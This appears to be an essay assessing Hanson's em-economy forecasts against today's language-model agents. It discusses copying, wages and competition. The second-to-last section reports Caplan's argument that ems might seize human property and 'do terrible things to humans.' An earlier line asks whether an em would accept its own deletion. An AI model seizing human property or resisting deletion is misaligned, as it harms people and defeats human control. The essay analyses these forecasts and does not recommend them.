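Some people think a loose version of the em era has already begun. Ozyrus (2023), in *Welcome to the decade of Em*, applied the word "Ems" to AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model set its own tasks. Ozyrus imagined a company replacing its marketing department with many such agents and one human expert to check their work. If the expert kept approving everything without changes, another agent would replace him too. Ozyrus expected the pairing of human workers with ChatGPT to end within several years. Three years later, Garicano still sees AI helping workers more often than replacing them, and says employment among translators hasn't fallen.

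Ozyrus compares agents with ems as workers, which is useful because an employer can copy either one and doesn't need it to resemble a human mind inside as long as it does the job. The claim that training on human text also reproduces part of the human mind is more controversial. One argument for it is that people's writing records much of what they know, how they argue and what they want, and a network has to capture some of those patterns to predict the text well. Sripada's comparison of human and machine cognition gives this view some support.

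Text records what people chose to write down and leaves out most of what their brains were doing. A language model can describe exhaustion convincingly and still work all night without slowing down. It also isn't based on any single person's life. Judged by size alone, it looks like a very incomplete copy of a brain. A model with 250 billion two-byte weights takes up 4 trillion bits, 1/250 of the memory Hanson assumed for one brain.

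A language model may therefore be a fair guide to how people would phrase a complaint or which common mistakes they would make. But Hanson's forecasts about work depend heavily on questions such as how long an em could concentrate and whether it would accept its own deletion, and a language model is a poor guide to those.

### Which arguments survive a failed premise

Hanson's talk separates what would be true of any robot from what would be true only of ems. Any robot mind that exists as a computer file can travel at the speed of light, needs no natural environment and can be copied cheaply. His argument for low wages requires little more than cheap copying and enough competition. It doesn't involve brains, so it can hold even if ems never arrive. His predictions that ems will be religious, married and untroubled by the end of a short-lived copy all depend on ems starting as human minds.

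Arguments from human nature can be fragile, as the debate over whether humans would be safe among ems shows. Hanson hopes that ems would leave human property alone, partly because they would also expect to retire and would rely on the same laws for protection. Caplan replies that many generations of ems would live within one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance over 100 generations would be about 39 percent. Yet he also thinks employers would choose docile ems who posed no serious threat. In a forecast at Econlib, he predicts that humans will stay in charge if AIs are robot-like, but that ems will probably do terrible things to humans if AIs are human-like, even though both kinds of mind can be copied.

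Arguments from copying and competition can also fail when their other premises are false. Anthropic can copy its models at will, yet it charged nearly seven times its serving costs in early 2026, because cheap copying doesn't guarantee enough competitors to push prices down to costs. But we can check the number of sellers and the price of chips without knowing what kind of mind the workers have.

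In *AI is Acceleration*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about the social impact of AI. This is defensible for wages, since he now applies his argument about low pay to AIs and ems alike. It is much harder to defend for timing, because his estimate relied on AI continuing to improve at its old pace.
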